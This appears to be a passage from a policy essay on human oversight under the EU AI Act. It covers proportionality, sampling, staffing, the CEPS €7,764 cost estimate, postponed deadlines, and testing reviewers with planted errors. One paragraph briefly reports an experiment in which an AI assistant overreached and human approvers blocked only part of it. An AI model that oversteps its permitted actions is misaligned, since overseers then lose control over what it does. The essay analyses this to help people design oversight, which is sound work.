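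How much oversight the Act requires for a system that makes millions of decisions depends largely on the meaning of "proportionate". Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Cost isn't one of these factors, and a system that makes more decisions can harm more people, so a high volume seems to call for more oversight. But the article requires overseers to have the abilities listed above only "as appropriate and proportionate". A company could reasonably argue that having people approve every decision would be disproportionate if it took 3,000 employees, as in the earlier invented example.

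One compromise is to check a random sample of decisions. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, 1% of them wrong, and reviewers check 1,000. At three minutes each, this takes 50 hours of work a day. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the sample, they find about 8 of the day's 10,000 errors. If an update doubles the error rate, they will find about 16 a day and should notice the change within a day or two. Random sampling can therefore meet the duty to monitor the system for anomalies, but it does almost nothing for the people affected by individual errors.

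People harmed by those errors need some way to complain. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that organisations planning their oversight look to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Staff handle far fewer cases this way than if they reviewed every decision, but as with appeals against Cigna's denials, the right helps only those who use it.

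### Who decides how many people?

Neither article sets a staffing level. Article 26 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources", so the deployer, which pays the overseers, also decides how many to hire.

The provider could limit this freedom, because the deployer must follow its instructions and carry out the oversight measures it specifies. If the instructions limited each reviewer to 150 cases a day, a deployer that assigned 1,000 would be breaking the Act. But such a limit would make the provider's product more expensive to use than a competitor's, so the provider has a reason to write something vaguer, such as "ensure adequate staffing".

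A regulator would also need evidence of the reviewers' workload. Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but these may not record how long a reviewer had a case open, because that depends on how the provider designed the logging.

### €7,764 a year

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives the official estimate of what oversight costs. CEPS, a Brussels research institute, carried out the study in late 2020 with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They added up three items for an average AI system, which they assumed costs €170,000 to develop.

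| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A tenth of an experienced data scientist's working year | €6,400 |
| Additional software | For example, to detect anomalies | €500 |
| Staff time | 27 hours at €32 for hiring, software upgrades and training | €864 |
| Total | | €7,764 |

The study acknowledges that the figure is a forecast based on assumptions. Oversight didn't fit its standard cost tables because nobody knew how many existing systems lacked oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. Industry experts consulted for the study said that €32 an hour was too low, but CEPS and its partners kept it because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector. They also budgeted only eight hours for "extensive staff training".

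A bigger weakness is that the estimate depends on the system's development cost, not the number of decisions it makes. A tenth of a working year is about 195 hours, or 45 minutes per working day. At three minutes per case, that allows 3,900 reviews a year. With an escalation rate of 2%, one such overseer could support a system that makes 195,000 decisions a year, or about 530 a day. The system in the invented example makes 10,000 an hour. Keeping its 13 reviewers on duty around the clock at €32 an hour each would cost about €3.6 million a year, roughly 470 times the official figure.

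The Commission used the estimate in its impact assessment, rounded to €5,000–8,000 a year, but left it out of the total. It put the maximum cost of the other requirements at €100–500 million for 2025 and noted that oversight costs fall on the user, not the supplier. Its upper estimate of AI investment was €65 billion, which would pay for about 380,000 systems at €170,000 each, and it expected 5–15% of systems to be high-risk. If each high-risk system had one user, oversight at €7,764 a year would add €150–450 million a year and roughly double the total, before deducting the oversight those users would have done anyway.

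The public argument about the Act's cost was mostly about other numbers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, or €31 billion over five years. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study's researchers replied that this calculation ignored what companies already do and applied the cost of all the requirements to every AI system, although they expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. They estimated €347–726 million for 2025. CEPS's argument is stronger, but both sides started from the same €7,764 for oversight, so their dispute doesn't test that figure. CEPS also accepts that the real costs could be higher or lower than its study estimated.

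The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the study for considering only compliance costs, and not consumers' trust or a heavier burden on small firms. For oversight, the most important omission is the value of catching errors. A three-minute review at €32 an hour costs €1.60. If 5% of reviewed decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, review saves more than it costs whenever an uncaught error costs more than €40. Wrongly refusing someone a loan or a job usually costs them far more than that, but as with insurance denials, most of the loss falls on the person, not the organisation that pays for the review.

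No company has yet had to comply with Article 14 or 26, so these forecasts can't be checked against actual compliance costs. A later study, described in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Act help or hindrance for SMEs*, estimates the Act's cost to small firms under four scenarios, one of them adapted from the same cost model.

### Postponed to December 2027

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would generally include breast-screening software,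 as a medical device.

In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still listed Commission guidelines on how the high-risk requirements apply as forthcoming, including those on risk management and quality management. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

The Commission planned to leave the technical detail to harmonised European standards. These are voluntary, but a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. A standard could therefore define "effectively" in measurable terms, for instance by setting a maximum caseload, a response time or a way to measure the detection rate. If it required only a stop button and a training certificate, a company could comply even if its reviewers caught almost no errors.

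### Does the duty give false assurance?

Naito argues that Article 14 assumes reviewers have enough capacity, so their approval may mean little once they are overloaded. Naito also cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person in the loop who takes the blame for a failure they had no real control over.

Naito's argument applies to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents. Naito explicitly excludes diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, because the number of patients limits the workload. Hiring is probably closer to patents, since applicants can use AI to write many more applications.

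The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* goes too far in saying there is "no evidence" that human oversight "actually works". Participants in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of an AI assistant's overreach when they had to approve every action. But Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so requiring overseers by law doesn't ensure that they will catch most errors.

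False assurance matters here because the promise of oversight affected what the EU was willing to allow. Campaign groups had asked for bans on several uses of AI, including predictive policing and the allocation of social security benefits. The Commission considered these bans in its impact assessment and rejected them, partly because it expected requirements such as "meaningful human oversight" to make an outright ban unnecessary. If the oversight is only nominal, that reason for allowing such uses is much weaker.

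The best defence of the duty is that Article 26 makes the deployer responsible, rather than the employee who reviews the cases. An employer that gives one person 1,000 cases a day has arguably failed to provide the necessary support, and a regulator has legal grounds to hold the employer responsible. Someone also has the authority to stop the system, and the deployer must suspend it when it looks dangerous. These duties are useful even if reviewers catch few individual errors, but they do little for a person whose application the system has wrongly rejected unless that person complains or a regulator investigates.

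Naito argues that the absolute number of serious failures matters, against those who would accept nominal oversight as long as AI has a lower error rate than people. That number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. For example, people who get 5% of 1,000 decisions wrong make 50 errors, while a system that gets 2% of 10,000 wrong makes 200. This is a good objection if the other 9,000 decisions are made only because AI lowered their cost. If people would otherwise have made all 10,000, the system reduces the errors from 500 to 200, and adding poor reviewers could make the result worse. Respondents to the Commission's consultation warned that human intervention could sometimes make a system's output less accurate.

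### Testing the overseers

Regulators could settle part of this disagreement by measuring how well overseers perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. Regulators would need an experiment to find out whether staff would notice when to press a stop button, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists and that staff have had training.

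The Act's approval procedure is poorly suited to such experiments. Under the Commission's plan, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance before selling them. Where an outside body does the assessment, the cost study allowed six hours for human oversight, with two spent reading documents and four testing. In either case, the assessment takes place before the deployer has hired reviewers, so it can't show what they will miss when they are tired and have a long queue.

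Deployers could run the test themselves with planted errors. Reviewing 100 planted cases at three minutes each takes five hours, or €160 at the study's wage. If preparing each case takes an hour, the total rises to about €3,360, which would add 43% to the official estimate of €7,764. A provider could spread the cost of preparation by making one large set of cases for all its customers, though it would have to replace them regularly so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. The test should also include correct decisions, to measure how often reviewers overturn them.

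A single minimum detection rate for every use would be hard to justify, because the break-even rate depends on what errors and reviews cost. The Commission could instead use its guidelines to ask deployers to measure their detection rate and report it to regulators, along with their caseload during the measurement. Regulators could then ask a deployer with a low rate to explain why it considers its oversight effective.
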